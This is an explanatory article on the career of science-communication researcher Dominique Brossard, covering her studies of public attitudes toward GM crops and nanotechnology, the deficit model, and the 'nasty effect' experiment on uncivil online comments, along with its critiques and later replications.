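# Dominique Brossard: career and research in science communication

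## Who is Dominique Brossard, and how did her career develop?

Dominique Brossard is a professor of life sciences communication at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (UW–Madison) who studies how the public forms opinions about contested technologies. She began with genetically modified (GM) crops, later studied nanotechnology, stem cell research and nuclear energy, and in recent years has added artificial intelligence. She chaired the Department of Life Sciences Communication (LSC) from 2013 to 2025. She also directs the Science Communication Incubator Lab (SCI Lab) at the Morgridge Institute for Research, a basic research institute that partners with the university.

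Brossard's field, science communication, is the academic study of how scientists, the media and the public discuss scientific matters. The term also covers the practice, including public lectures, museum exhibits and press releases. Researchers in the field study why some people think GM crops are safe to eat and others don't, whom each group trusts, and how news stories and comment threads affect people's opinions, rather than whether the crops are safe. Brossard works on these questions largely through surveys and experiments. Most of her papers have several authors, and the first is often a student.

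Much of this research challenges the deficit model, the older assumption that people oppose a technology because they lack knowledge and that more facts will win their support. Brossard and Nisbet (2007), in *Deference to Scientific Authority Among a Low Information Public*, surveyed New York State residents by mail about agricultural biotechnology and found that scientific knowledge played a modest role, while people relied heavily on their values and on trust. The best-informed people are also frequently the most polarized on GM food and climate change, according to UW–Madison's *Research communications experts partner with Morgridge Institute*, whereas they should agree with each other if missing facts were the main problem. Facts can also backfire. In university research described in Morgridge Institute's *Developing the science of science communication*, telling people not to worry about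 mRNA vaccines because the vaccines won't change their DNA raised fears of gene editing, which does change DNA. In the same piece, Brossard advises scientists not to "assume to know what people value".

### From plant biotechnology to communication

Brossard traces her approach to a childhood in Argentina, then Nicaragua, Ethiopia and Uruguay, followed by nine years in France. In the Morgridge Institute's 2026 profile *SCI Lab*, she recalls how eye-opening it was that a view seen as conservative in one country can be seen as liberal in another.

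Brossard first trained in the life sciences, earning a bachelor's degree in biology in France and then a master's in plant biotechnology at the Ecole Nationale d'Agronomie de Toulouse. She still describes herself as an agronomical engineer. Wisconsin Academy's short biography, *Dominique Brossard*, also lists two jobs outside the university. She spent five years at the consulting firm Accenture, working in change management (helping an organization's staff adapt to new systems and structures). She was also communication coordinator for the Agricultural Biotechnology Support Project II, a US-funded effort to bring GM crops to farmers in developing countries, where her work combined public relations, marketing and strategic communication. Brossard has therefore helped promote agricultural biotechnology as well as studied what the public thinks of it, which is relevant when reading her research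 on GM crops.

She moved into social science at Cornell University, earning a Master of Professional Studies and then a PhD, both in communication. Academic Tree's *Dominique Brossard, Ph.D* dates the doctorate to 2002 and names Bruce Lewenstein as her adviser. Academic Tree is a database of who trained whom that users help correct, so the year is slightly less certain than if it came from a university record. Her dissertation dealt with media effects, public perceptions of science, and "authoritarian attitudes" towards decisions about agricultural biotechnology. "Authoritarian" here refers only to the view that decisions about the technology don't need to take citizens' input into account. Her later work on deference to scientific authority, a lasting disposition to leave decisions about science to scientists, starts from much the same idea.

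By May 2007, Brossard was an assistant professor in UW–Madison's School of Journalism and Mass Communication, according to *Survey examines Americans' trust in science* (Chaptman, 2007). She later moved to LSC, the department she would go on to lead, as an associate professor. In a PBS Wisconsin transcript of a public talk from that period, the host introduced her as leader of the group on the societal implications of nanotechnology at a research center funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF). She taught strategic communication, with an emphasis on science and risk.

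### Twelve years as chair

Brossard chaired LSC from 2013 to 2025. The department is part of the university's College of Agricultural and Life Sciences (CALS) and began as what she calls the nation's first department of agricultural journalism. In UW–Madison CALS's *Q&A*, an interview from April 2025, she said that her years at Accenture had prepared her for the management side of the job, and that her training in both agronomy and communication had helped her connect quickly with the college's other departments.

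In the interview, she mostly described how the department rebuilt its teaching. LSC revised its bachelor's and master's degrees with employers' needs in mind. It also created a graduate certificate and a PhD minor in science communication, for students who take their main degree elsewhere, and an undergraduate certificate, which had 274 students when she was interviewed. Enrollment has kept growing since she left the chair. Tracy (2026), in *A Message from our Chair*, reported 292 students in the undergraduate certificate in June 2026 and another 46 in the graduate certificate and the PhD minor. For comparison, 44 undergraduates completed their studies with the department that year.

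The change Brossard seemed proudest of was a PhD in science communication, which she called the first in the nation. She said it was "launched", but Tracy describes the program as "newly renamed", which suggests that LSC gave an existing doctorate a new title and focus rather than starting a new one. The first four students to enter under the new name arrived in the fall of 2025, just after her term ended. The name still matters for a young discipline, because hiring committees can see from it that a graduate specialized in science communication, which they couldn't see from a general communication degree.

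Hiring was her other priority. She said the department was small and could not meet all the demand for its research, teaching and outreach. Her most satisfying achievement as chair, she said, was recruiting and mentoring a group of younger scholars and teachers, some of whom had recently won tenure. She did not say how many new posts there were, so it is hard to judge how much the faculty grew.

Her term as chair ended in the summer of 2025. UW–Madison CALS's *CALS department chairs for 2025-26* (2025) lists Michael Xenos, a colleague in the department who studies digital media and politics, as her successor. By June 2026, William Tracy was signing the department's annual letter as interim chair, and UW–Madison CALS's *CALS department chairs for 2026-27* lists him in the same role. Several outdated university web pages still list Brossard as chair.

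### The work with Dietram Scheufele

Much of Brossard's career has overlapped with that of Dietram Scheufele, a German-American scholar of political and science communication. Scheufele joined the Cornell faculty in 1999, while she was a graduate student there, and moved to UW–Madison in 2004. Science has been the main subject of their joint work, though they also published a 2004 paper with Matthew Nisbet and Erik Nisbet in *Political Communication* on how people's social surroundings and sources of information affect their participation in politics. Brossard and Scheufele later wrote together for the journal *Science* and for *The New York Times*, where their opinion piece described an experiment on how rude reader comments change perceptions of nanotechnology.

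At UW–Madison the two worked through the Science, Media and the Public research group (SCIMEP), which Brossard co-directed. SCIMEP is a fairly conventional academic group of faculty, postdoctoral researchers and students who run studies and publish them. Its *Faculty and Postdocs* list includes Brossard, Scheufele and Xenos, along with Nan Li, who studies visual communication and how policymakers regard scientific evidence, and Todd Newman, who evaluates programs that train scientists to communicate. It also includes Mikhaila Calice, a postdoctoral researcher who earned her PhD in the department and studies how communities can take part in decisions about local energy projects. The group shares credit for its papers. Under *Public opinion*, SCIMEP lists a 2012 article, with Peter Ladwig as first author, on whether feeling familiar with a technology is the same as knowing facts about it, and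 a 2015 comparison of attitudes toward nanotechnology in the United States and Singapore, with Xuan Liang as first author. Brossard and Scheufele appear later in both author lists.

The SCI Lab grew out of a separate concern that universities spend heavily on public outreach without knowing whether it works. LSC and the Morgridge Institute began working on this together some years before the lab existed. Morgridge was helping to run science programs that brought more than 30,000 participants a year to a campus building, where researchers could test different messages and activities on them. Brossard and Scheufele became affiliates of the institute as part of that arrangement. An NSF grant then allowed researchers to study whether face-to-face engagement can make debates about new technologies, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, less polarized.

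In 2022 the Morgridge Institute and LSC launched the SCI Lab, led by Brossard and Scheufele. The institute describes it as a test bed where researchers and outreach professionals can try new ideas and measure the results. It also argues that Wisconsin is a good location because the state is politically divided and has fought over embryonic stem cell research and other technologies, so a method that works there has been tested on a mixed audience. The lab would still have to test whether that method works in a state with a different political mix.

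One of its projects in 2026 examines how people in Wisconsin see nuclear energy and the prospect of new plants. The state legislature and the Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities, paid for the study, and Paul Wilson, a nuclear engineer at the university, directs it. Brossard thinks opinion on nuclear power is shifting, partly because climate change has given younger people a reason to reconsider it. She also wants such projects to reach people who seldom have a say in official decisions, including religious communities, labor unions and rural residents. In another project, she and the Morgridge investigator Ron Stewart are preparing to survey biomedical researchers across the country about where they use AI in their work and how they feel about it.

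Scheufele resigned from UW–Madison effective August 15, 2026, according to a *Wisconsin State Journal* story excerpted in the UW–Madison Clip Sheet.

### Honors, advisory work and present posts

Brossard received the first of her larger honors in November 2012, when she and Scheufele were among four UW–Madison faculty members to become Kavli Frontiers of Science fellows. The fellows were invited to a symposium for outstanding young scientists in Irvine, California. Scheufele chaired the session on science communication, and Brossard spoke in it (UW–Madison CALS, *Dominique Brossard and Dietram Scheufele named Kavli Frontiers of Science fellows*, 2012). After she became chair, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) also made her a fellow, citing her "distinguished contributions" to understanding in her area.

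In May 2017 Brossard became a fellow of the International Communication Association, a status that recognizes distinguished scholarly contributions to communication research as a whole, according to UW–Madison Life Sciences Communication's *LSC chair Dominique Brossard named Fellow of International Communication Association* (2017). The American Academy of Arts & Sciences, a national honorary society founded in 1780, elected her in April 2026 as one of five new members from UW–Madison in a class of nearly 250.

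In August 2025, Brossard received the Sharon Dunwoody Excellence in Mentoring Award from ComSHER, the science, health, environment and risk division of an American association of journalism and communication educators. In a post that month, she thanked the former students and colleagues who had nominated her (Brossard, 2025). Her students often appear as first authors, so the award may reflect how she works better than her fellowships do.

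Her advisory work has stayed fairly close to her research subjects. She served on two committees of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government and public on science. One, a committee of 20 experts, reviewed the economic, agronomic, health and safety effects of genetically engineered crops. The other dealt with science literacy and public perceptions of science. During the COVID-19 pandemic she contributed to a rapid consultation on how to encourage protective behavior on college campuses. UW–Madison Life Sciences Communication summarized its advice as stressing social solidarity, working with students to write and share messages, and avoiding amplifying misinformation.

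Her other posts were less tied to a single topic. In 2015 she joined the advisory committee of a new AAAS institute for public engagement with science, which would focus first on climate change. In September 2018 she joined the National Academies' Board on Life Sciences, which organizes and oversees studies on the life sciences and their effects on society, according to UW–Madison CALS's *Dominique Brossard selected to serve on NASEM's Board on Life Sciences* (2018). At the time of her April 2025 interview, she had also recently joined the advisory committee of the Academies' division for the behavioral and social sciences and education. UW–Madison's *Dominique Brossard* lists her as chair of the committee that advises the NSF's directorate for social, behavioral and economic sciences, which funds research like her own.

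Before leaving the chair, Brossard said she planned to concentrate on research at the SCI Lab and do more for the university as a whole. In line with that plan, as of the end of 2026 she is a professor in LSC and director and principal investigator of the SCI Lab. She is also affiliated with four other UW–Madison centers, which cover science and technology studies, energy, global health and the environment. UW–Madison CALS's *CALS APC Members for the 2026-27 Academic Year* lists her as LSC's voting member on the college's academic planning council.

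## How do people judge technologies they know little about?

Brossard argues that people rely mostly on their existing values, their religion if they have one, and their sense of who ought to make the decision. Few people have reason to learn how a gene gets into a maize plant, but most will still give a pollster an opinion. She developed this view through surveys on GM crops and nanotechnology. Her earlier study of volunteers who watched birds for science looked at people who did learn some science, which gave their attitudes a chance to change.

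### Leaving it to the scientists

Deference to scientific authority is the disposition to leave decisions about science to scientists. Researchers measure it by asking how far people agree with general statements, such as that scientists know best what is good for the public, or that scientists should do what they think is best even if they then have to persuade everyone else. A person could agree with both statements and still dislike GM crops, so a correlation between deference and support for the crops is informative.

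In their 2007 survey of a random sample of 1,500 people, Brossard and Nisbet compared deference, knowledge, news use and other factors as explanations for support. Deference was more closely tied to support than knowledge was. Chaptman reported that many people used deference as a shortcut in place of both media coverage and technical knowledge. This can be a reasonable way to form an opinion, since people who can't evaluate a toxicology study may still have a view on whether to trust toxicologists.

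"We trust scientists to the point that we defer to them," Brossard said at the time. This conflates trust with deference. Trusting scientists means thinking they are competent and honest, and deferring to them means thinking they should make the decision. You can believe scientists who say a GM crop is safe to eat and still want voters to decide whether farmers may plant it.

Brossard later took up this problem with Howell, Wirz and other colleagues in *Deference and decision-making in science and society* (2020). They pointed out that researchers often confused deference with trust, and that nobody had tested the concept's central claim, by then more than a decade old, that deferential people want scientists rather than the public to decide. Their analysis supported the claim and found that deference went beyond confidence in scientists to include authoritarian views about who gets a say.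 Some of what earlier surveys called deference may still have been ordinary trust, and the 2007 result comes from a single state.

### Religion as a filter

Few people outside the field had heard much about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a meter, so it suited Brossard's question even better than GM crops did. *Religiosity as a perceptual filter* (Brossard, Scheufele, Kim and Lewenstein, 2009) used a survey of 706 people in the United States to examine how support for funding nanotechnology varied with the strength of people's religious beliefs and their knowledge of the technology. More religious people were less supportive. Nanowerk (2011) reports that knowledge had little influence, and suggests that reactions to nanotechnology were modeled on earlier religious worries about biotechnology.

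"Filter" is meant to be a stronger claim than "religious people like it less". Ho, Dalrymple and colleagues, in *Religious beliefs and public attitudes toward nanotechnology*, define a religious filter as a link between the benefits people see in a technology and their attitude toward it, where the strength of the link depends on how religious they are. The same idea applies to knowledge. A simple model has this form:

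support = a + b × knowledge − c × religiosity − d × (knowledge × religiosity)

The last term represents the filter. With this term, each additional piece of knowledge changes support by b − d × religiosity, so the more religious a person is, the less it adds to their support.

In an invented example, religiosity runs from 0 to 10, and a = 5, b = 0.5, c = 0.1 and d = 0.05. A person with no religious belief and no knowledge of nanotechnology scores 5 on support, and a very religious person with no knowledge scores 4. If both then learn the same four facts, the nonreligious person rises to 7 while the very religious person stays at 4. The gap between them grows from one point to three, even though they know the same things. A researcher who averaged over both people would conclude that knowledge had only a modest effect, when it had a large effect on one of them and none on the other.

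A fact probably does so little for the second person because it doesn't bear on the objection. Someone who thinks humans shouldn't remake nature at that level can learn how a nanoparticle works and still object just as much. Scheufele has made the same point about embryonic stem cell research, where more knowledge went with more support mainly among less religious people.

Evidence from other countries is mixed. Ho and colleagues found that Americans were less likely than people in many European countries to call nanotechnology morally acceptable. More religious countries were generally less accepting, even after the researchers controlled for each country's research output and its students' science scores. But a pattern across countries doesn't show how religion affects individuals' thinking, and *The morality of attitudes toward nanotechnology* (2010), a survey of 750 people in Germany,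 found that traditional religiosity was unrelated to attitudes. Most of those respondents were unfamiliar with nanotechnology and had an indifferent or ambiguous attitude toward it, if they had one at all. Religious beliefs can't do much to filter people's opinions when they haven't formed any, though many Americans presumably hadn't either.

*Value predispositions as perceptual filters* (Liang, Ho and colleagues, 2015), which Brossard co-wrote, found that Singaporeans knew more about nanotechnology than Americans did, and saw more benefits and fewer risks in it. This fits the deficit model, but the two countries differ in so many other ways that the comparison can't show whether knowledge was responsible.

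### What the bird-watchers learned

A single survey can show that knowledge and support are weakly related, but not what happens to support when people learn more. *Scientific knowledge and attitude change* (Brossard, Lewenstein and Bonney, 2005) came closer to showing this by evaluating the Birdhouse Network, a citizen science project in which volunteers collected data for scientists to analyze. The Cornell Lab of Ornithology ran the project from 1996 until 2007, when the lab absorbed it into another one. Volunteers put up nest boxes, checked them through the breeding season, and reported which species had moved in, how many eggs they laid and when the young left. The lab wanted data for research, but it also hoped volunteers would learn more science and view it more favorably.

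The evaluators mailed questionnaires to the first 300 people who signed up, before the project materials reached them. At the end of the season they surveyed 200 of those people and another 200 participants who hadn't received the first questionnaire. Including the second group was useful because answering questions about birds can itself make people pay more attention to them. For comparison, the evaluators also surveyed 400 members of the lab who weren't in any of its citizen science projects, and a different 400 at the end (MEERA's *The Birdhouse Network Detailed Profile*).

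| Outcome | Measure | Change among participants |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of bird biology | Score from 0 to 10 | Increased |
| Understanding of the scientific process | Participants' own rating, then an open question to check it | None detected |
| Attitude toward science | Adapted national survey scale, from −8 to +8 | None detected |
| Attitude toward the environment | Standard scale of views on humans' place in nature | None detected |

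Volunteers learned about birds, but the evaluators detected no other change. CAISE, a center for informal science education, later suggested some plausible reasons in a report. Most volunteers had probably joined to learn about birds rather than research methods, the kits included little about how science works, and the procedure didn't require people to reflect on it. Brossard and her co-authors drew on the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a theory of persuasion in which attitudes change most durably when people think hard about a message. Volunteers already had plenty to think about while counting eggs. The researchers concluded that a project has to make the scientific issues explicit for participants to notice them.

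The attitude results are harder to interpret because the volunteers already had very positive views of science and the environment. That left little room for improvement, and the scales may have been too coarse to detect what there was. The main lesson in MEERA's profile, which is based on information from Bonney and Brossard, is that no existing questionnaire was good enough to measure the effects they had hoped to find. Bonney worked for the lab that ran the project, which would normally be a reason for caution, but the evaluators reported mostly disappointing results.

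Other projects had mixed results. CAISE describes volunteers who tested Pennsylvania streams for acid rain, and their general attitudes toward science didn't seem to change either. Among hikers who mapped invasive plants, nine of 33 respondents said they understood the scientific process better afterwards. In an astronomy project, 333 participants became more positive about science over six months, and the change was related to how socially active they were in the project. The Cornell Lab later ran a project in which the public could help choose the questions and explore the data as well as collect it. More than 16,000 people joined, and those who contributed actively came to understand scientific inquiry better, according to the Lab's *The Bird Cams Lab Experience*. That fits the 2005 diagnosis fairly well, in that people learn about the scientific process when the project has them take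 part in more of it.

### Is the deficit model wrong, then?

Brossard's three studies go against the idea that people oppose technologies mainly because they lack facts, though some are stronger evidence than others. Each goes against one of the idea's predictions: that knowledge strongly predicts support, that it does so for religious and nonreligious people alike, and that teaching people science makes them view it more favorably. The bird study is the weakest evidence about contested technologies because bluebirds are not controversial.

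The two surveys have a different problem in that they only show correlations. People may want scientists to be in charge of GM crops because they already like the crops, or education could be raising both deference and support. Short knowledge quizzes are also noisy, which makes a real relationship look weaker than it is. And if almost nobody knows much about nanotechnology, differences in knowledge can't explain much of the difference in opinion. Knowledge could still matter a good deal once people acquire some.

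There is experimental evidence that knowledge does affect attitudes. McPhetres, Rutjens, Weinstein and Brisson (2019), in *Modifying attitudes about modified foods*, first found that knowledge of GM science predicted attitudes toward GM food even after accounting for general science knowledge. They then taught students the science behind GM food over five weeks. The students became more positive about it, more willing to eat it, and less inclined to see it as risky. This is about the strongest finding against Brossard's position, because it concerns the technology she started with and the researchers changed what people knew instead of just measuring it.

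Polls on nanotechnology had found that the few people who said they knew a lot about it were much more likely to think its benefits outweighed its risks. Some researchers inferred that support would grow as the public became familiar with it. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this "familiarity hypothesis" with an experiment in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009). People given balanced information interpreted it according to their cultural values and became more divided, rather than uniformly more supportive. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2009) published a brief on this line of research, including a survey experiment with some 1,800 Americans, under the label "culturally biased assimilation". On this account, those who expected support to grow had the causation at least partly backwards, because people who are keen on new technology read about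 it.

Both results can be right, because five weeks of teaching differs greatly from a short text in a survey, and students in a class aren't a cross-section of the public. The strong version of the anti-deficit view, that facts don't change minds, looks false. A narrower version still holds, which is that differences in knowledge explain rather little of the existing disagreement, and the same information can push different people in different directions. Even this version is discouraging for someone planning a public information campaign, which is usually much closer to a short text than to a five-week course.

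### From findings to advice

Brossard helped turn this research into official advice as a member of a National Academies committee. The National Institutes of Health had asked the Academies to examine how science literacy relates to public support for science. The committee's report, *Science Literacy* (2016), distinguishes knowledge of basic facts from an understanding of scientific practices, such as how to test a hypothesis, and from an understanding of science as a social process, including peer review, funding and conflicts of interest. Many surveys measure mainly knowledge of facts, so someone could score poorly on them and still be good at recognizing who funded a study.

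Americans did well on most measures of science knowledge, but their attitudes on subjects like climate change may be hard to change because values and beliefs also shape them, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The committee, of which Brossard was one member, found a small positive relationship between knowledge and attitudes toward science in general, and no good evidence that raising science literacy would appreciably increase support for science. These findings are close to what her own studies suggest, but the committee drew on a much larger literature than hers.

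The other report, *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), dealt mostly with the crops themselves. The committee found no substantiated evidence that foods from the GM crops then on the market were riskier to eat than foods from conventionally bred ones. It also found little sign that the crops had delivered one promised benefit, faster growth in US yields, and it called the evolution of resistant weeds and insects a major agricultural problem. It recommended that regulators judge a new plant by its characteristics and possible hazards, not by the technique that produced it. It also stressed that decisions about these crops involve social and legal questions as well as scientific ones. A committee that believed in the deficit model would have had less reason to add that last point.

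Five years later Brossard took on a newer version of the deficit idea, in which the public lacks trust rather than facts. *The Trust Fallacy* (2021), written by Nicole Krause, Scheufele, Isabelle Freiling and Brossard for *American Scientist*, opens with a televised warning from late 2020. Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York, had said that about half of Americans didn't trust the new COVID-19 vaccines and that nobody would take a vaccine they didn't trust. *The Trust Fallacy* argues that mistaken beliefs about a collapse of trust misdirect money and policy and politicize science, and that a healthy democracy needs some skepticism of science alongside trust in it. Scientists can lose trust through their own communication, such as by ignoring an audience's values, hiding uncertainty or promising simple solutions.

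The long-run data mostly supported the paper's argument. Cary Funk of the Pew Research Center explained at a National Academies event that Americans' confidence in the scientific community had stayed fairly stable since 1973, and 88% agreed that scientists were "dedicated people who work for the good of humanity". Cuomo's prediction didn't hold up well, since most Americans had received at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine by the end of 2021, though some had employers who required it.

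But a stable average can hide a split, just as an average effect of knowledge can. Republicans are 22 percentage points less likely than Democrats to express at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, according to *The Strange New Politics of Science* in Issues in Science and Technology. The essay treats this polarization as a threat to expert institutions and possibly to society as a whole. It also warns scientists about losing trust, so its case against a general crisis of trust shouldn't be read as a case for not worrying about trust at all.

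Alan Leshner, a former head of the AAAS, agreed with them about trust but still ended up near the old deficit model. In *Trust in Science Is Not the Problem* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2021), he argued that some people ignore scientific advice because they don't understand how science works, including why its evidence is usually somewhat uncertain. He cited a survey in which 86% of scientists considered vaccines such as the one for measles, mumps and rubella safe, compared with 68% of the public. On evolution the gap was 98% to 65%. The percentages alone don't show how much of each gap comes from not knowing the science and how much from values that lead people to reject it, a question Brossard's research suggests.

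## What did the experiment on uncivil online comments find?

By the early 2010s, people who knew little about a technology often got their impressions of it from the internet. In *Science, New Media, and the Public*, a short article published in the journal *Science* in January 2013, Brossard and Scheufele reported that 60% of Americans looking for information on a specific scientific issue named the internet as their main source. Only 12% got science news from the websites of print newspapers and magazines, while almost half relied on blogs and other nontraditional online sources.

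Brossard and Scheufele saw some benefits in this. People who spent more time online had more positive attitudes toward science, even after controlling for newspaper and television use, and online sources seemed to be narrowing the knowledge gap between more and less educated people. But traditional outlets were cutting their science coverage, search engines were steering people toward some information and away from the rest, and readers now saw each story alongside other people's reactions. Likes and comments can make a story seem important, popular or wrong, whatever its author meant. Brossard and Scheufele ended the article with a warning, reprinted in Grow's *Communicating science in the digital age* (2013), that these online dynamics could come to affect public views of science more than the research itself.

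*Science as social object*, a Joho the Blog response to the article, objected that research spreads online only because people care enough to share it, so it will always pick up meanings its authors didn't intend. That seems right, but it doesn't show how much those meanings matter. Brossard and Scheufele could already cite an experiment on this, which their group had presented at a conference and was about to publish in full.

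### How the experiment worked

In *The “Nasty Effect”*, Anderson, Brossard and colleagues (2014) studied how rudeness affects "lurkers", people who read online discussions without joining in. They suspected that hostile comments lead lurkers to judge an issue by the values they already hold instead of by the information in front of them. Nanotechnology suited the test because it was still unfamiliar. Their co-authors were Scheufele, Michael Xenos and Peter Ladwig. The *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication* published the paper online in early 2013.

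The experiment used a sample of 1,183 adults meant to represent the US population. (Early coverage of a conference talk, quoted in Scientific American's *More on rudeness, civility, and the care and feeding of online conversations* (2013), gave the number as 2,338.) The researchers first asked participants how much they supported nanotechnology. Everyone then read the same post, on a fictitious blog, about nanosilver, tiny silver particles that manufacturers can add to products to kill bacteria but that may also contaminate water. The researchers had worked with a science writer to balance the post's coverage of risks and benefits.

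Comments, supposedly from other readers, appeared below the post. Participants were randomly assigned to see either civil or uncivil comments, with half in each group. The two sets matched in content, length and intensity, according to Brossard and Scheufele's (2013) *Reader comments reduce credibility of online stories*, a reprint of their *New York Times* article about the experiment. Both sets included support for nanosilver and worry about it, but only the uncivil set had insults and curse words. One comment called anyone who couldn't see the benefits "an idiot", and another called readers stupid if they weren't thinking of the fish. In an NPR interview, published by WFDD as *Nasty Effect*, Brossard described these insults as "quite tame" by online standards.

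Participants then rated the risks of nanotechnology, and the researchers used regression to see which factors predicted the ratings. Leaving out age, gender and several other variables, the model looks roughly like this:

risk = a + b × support + c × religiosity + u × uncivil + d × (uncivil × support) + e × (uncivil × religiosity)

Here "uncivil" is 1 for people who saw the rude comments and 0 for everyone else. If rudeness worried all readers equally, u would be positive and the last two terms, called interactions, would be zero. If its effect depended on readers' prior support or religiosity, d or e would differ from zero.

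### No overall effect, but some polarization

Incivility had no significant direct effect on perceived risk, contrary to the researchers' first hypothesis, but it did interact with readers' support for nanotechnology and with their religiosity. Opponents of nanotechnology saw more risk if they had read the rude comments, and supporters saw less. More religious readers also saw more risk than less religious ones, but only when the comments were rude. This fits the idea of religiosity as a perceptual filter, although here the filter seems to have depended on incivility.

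Marie-Claire Shanahan, a science education researcher at the University of Calgary, examined the paper's statistics in a blog post, *Please don’t blindly follow PopSci’s lead and get rid of comment spaces* (2013). She pointed out that all the variables together explained 17% of the variation in perceived risk, and the two interactions only about 1%. By her reading of the coefficients, when the comments were rude, each extra point of support on a ten-point scale lowered perceived risk by a further 0.09 points on a five-point scale, and each extra point of religiosity raised it by 0.07.

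A hypothetical example shows how rude comments can polarize readers without changing their average rating of risk. Two equally religious readers see the same post and comments, but one scores 9 on support for nanotechnology and the other scores 1. After civil comments, the supporter would rate the risk at 2.5 and the opponent at 3.5. The example also assumes that rudeness makes no difference to someone who scores 5. The supporter is four points above 5, so rude comments lower that reader's rating by 4 × 0.09 = 0.36, to about 2.1. (The 0.09 is Shanahan's, but the starting numbers are invented.) The opponent is four points below 5, so rude comments raise that reader's rating by the same amount, to about 3.9. The gap between them grows from 1 point to about 1.7, while their average stays at 3.

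Shanahan described the interactions as changing perceived risk by only 1–2%, which is the change for a single point of support or religiosity. Between the strongest supporter and the strongest opponent, it adds up to about 0.8 points on the risk scale. Few people feel that strongly about nanotechnology, so an effect of this size can still explain very little of the variation across the whole public. Her 1% figure is the better guide to how much rude comments matter for readers in general, while the worked example better shows how much they might matter for people with firm views.

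She also noticed that the signs for both interactions in the paper's table seemed to be the reverse of those in its text. This may be a matter of coding, since labeling the civil group 1 instead of the uncivil group would reverse both signs. *Social Identity Threat Motivates Science-Discrediting Online Comments*, a later paper, reports the finding on support in the same direction as the original paper's text.

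The researchers randomized the comments but couldn't randomize people's prior views. The experiment is therefore good evidence that tone affected some readers differently from others, but weaker evidence that support or religiosity caused the difference, because supporters and opponents probably differ in other ways too.

### "This Story Stinks"

*This Story Stinks*, Scheufele and Brossard's March 2013 article in *The New York Times*, made the experiment's results sound stronger than they were. They wrote that a personal attack in a comment was enough to make participants see a greater downside to the technology than before. But there was no such effect overall, and among supporters the effect went the other way. They also wrote that comments can distort what readers think an article reported, but the paper's finding was about the perceived risk of nanotechnology. They called the distorting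 effect of online nastiness "bound to be quite substantial" while admitting that it was hard to quantify. On NPR, Brossard said that people who saw the rude comments "became more against the technology", which was true of only some of them.

*Popular Science* closed the comments on its new articles that September. In *Why We're Shutting Off Our Comments* (2013), Suzanne LaBarre, the magazine's online content director, quoted the *Times* article at length and argued that commenters shape public opinion, which shapes policy, which shapes what research gets funded. She also mentioned a second study, in which firm but polite disagreement between commenters affected readers' perception of science. The magazine planned to keep comments open on selected articles.

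The experiment was poor support for this decision. Columbia Journalism Review (2013) objected that it came nowhere near showing influence as broad as LaBarre described. The experiment tested only the first step in her argument and found a small effect. More importantly, nobody in the experiment read the post without comments. When the NPR host assumed that one group had, Brossard corrected him. The experiment compared rude comments with polite ones, so it can't show that a site does better with no comments than with well-moderated ones. If anything, it points toward moderation, because Brossard and Scheufele reported that people who read the civil comments kept the views they came with.

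*Popular Science* had other reasons for closing its comments. LaBarre complained of trolls and spambots, and another editor, quoted in a Poynter round-up, said that comments in their existing form weren't doing readers "much of a service". Even without the nanosilver experiment, a magazine can reasonably decide that moderation isn't worth the effort.

Shanahan also objected that closing comments would shut out useful discussion. She had studied the comments on four health stories in the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail*, and found patients correcting a reporter's account of ADHD, people with medical knowledge explaining whether the smell of peanuts can trigger an allergic reaction, and commenters asking each other for evidence. Her assistant had first removed the uncivil and off-topic comments, so the study shows what good moderation could preserve, not what readers usually find under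 a news story.

Brossard wasn't asking news sites to close their comment sections. The *Times* article listed that as one option, along with rules and active moderation, and on NPR she said she didn't want heavy editing either. She thought the main difficulty was the volume of comments, since the *Times* article had drawn 400 in two hours before the paper stopped accepting more. Requiring real identities hadn't solved the problem. A Milwaukee newspaper that covered the experiment made commenters log in through Facebook and still got nasty comments.

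Her research group nevertheless counted the magazine's decision among the study's impacts in *Incorporating Science Communication Research into the University Classroom* (2014). The summary also describes an undergraduate course in which students compared how the journal paper, the news coverage, the *Times* article and a parody newspaper presented the finding. This is a good exercise because the finding changed so much between the journal paper and *Popular Science*.

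### Later tests

*Gibt es den "Nasty Effect"?* (2020) ("Does the 'nasty effect' exist?"), from the University of Zurich, is the closest replication. It repeated the experiment with 162 people and added nuclear power as a second technology. The effect appeared only for nuclear power, and only in combination with people's prior attitudes. With so few participants, split between two technologies, the study could easily have missed an effect for nanotechnology, because an interaction that explains about 1% of the variation takes many hundreds of people to detect reliably. The small sample also means that the result for nuclear power could be a fluke. It does fit Scheufele's earlier suggestion, in an interview about climate change, that rude comments should matter more on topics where readers already have established values for them to resonate with.

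Experiments on political topics have also had mixed results. *Incivility in user comments on online news articles* (Lück and Nardi, 2019) reviews several of them. In one, Hwang and colleagues put civil or uncivil comments under a YouTube video about health care. The uncivil comments made viewers think the public was more polarized, but didn't directly polarize their own attitudes. In an earlier experiment with blogs, uncivil commentary made readers who disagreed with it more certain of their views and readers who agreed with it less certain, so incivility may somewhat hurt the side that uses it.

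Lück and Nardi ran their own experiment with 427 people in Germany, on whether the country should take in refugees. They expected rude comments to do the most harm when they also contradicted the reader's opinion. Incivility seemed to be bad for the discussion, but they couldn't confirm that this combination was the worst. They measured outcomes such as open-mindedness and willingness to talk to the other side, so the result doesn't directly contradict the nanotechnology experiment. But it counts against the simple explanation that people hold their views more firmly because someone on the other side was rude to them.

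The evidence on emotions and on trust in news organizations looks more consistent. Rosenberg (2025), in *Incivility makes me angrier than uncivil disagreement*, found that uncivil news comments increased anger and anxiety, whether or not they expressed disagreement. *Toxic Talk* (2018), from Brossard's group, deals with how online incivility can undermine people's perceptions of media. Masullo, Tenenboim and Lu (2021), in *Toxic atmosphere effect*, used two experiments to argue that uncivil comments make a whole news outlet seem less credible, not just the story above them. This would have been a better argument for *Popular Science* if the research had existed in 2013, though it too is about incivility rather than comments as such.

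The nanosilver experiment differed from ordinary reading. People read one post and one set of comments, on a subject most of them had barely thought about, and then answered questions. That can't show whether the effect lasts until the next day, builds up over years of reading comments, or fades as people get used to insults. It also can't show how many readers would have scrolled down to the comments without being asked. Brossard wondered what harsher comments would do if tame ones had an effect, but readers might also find an obvious troll easier to dismiss.

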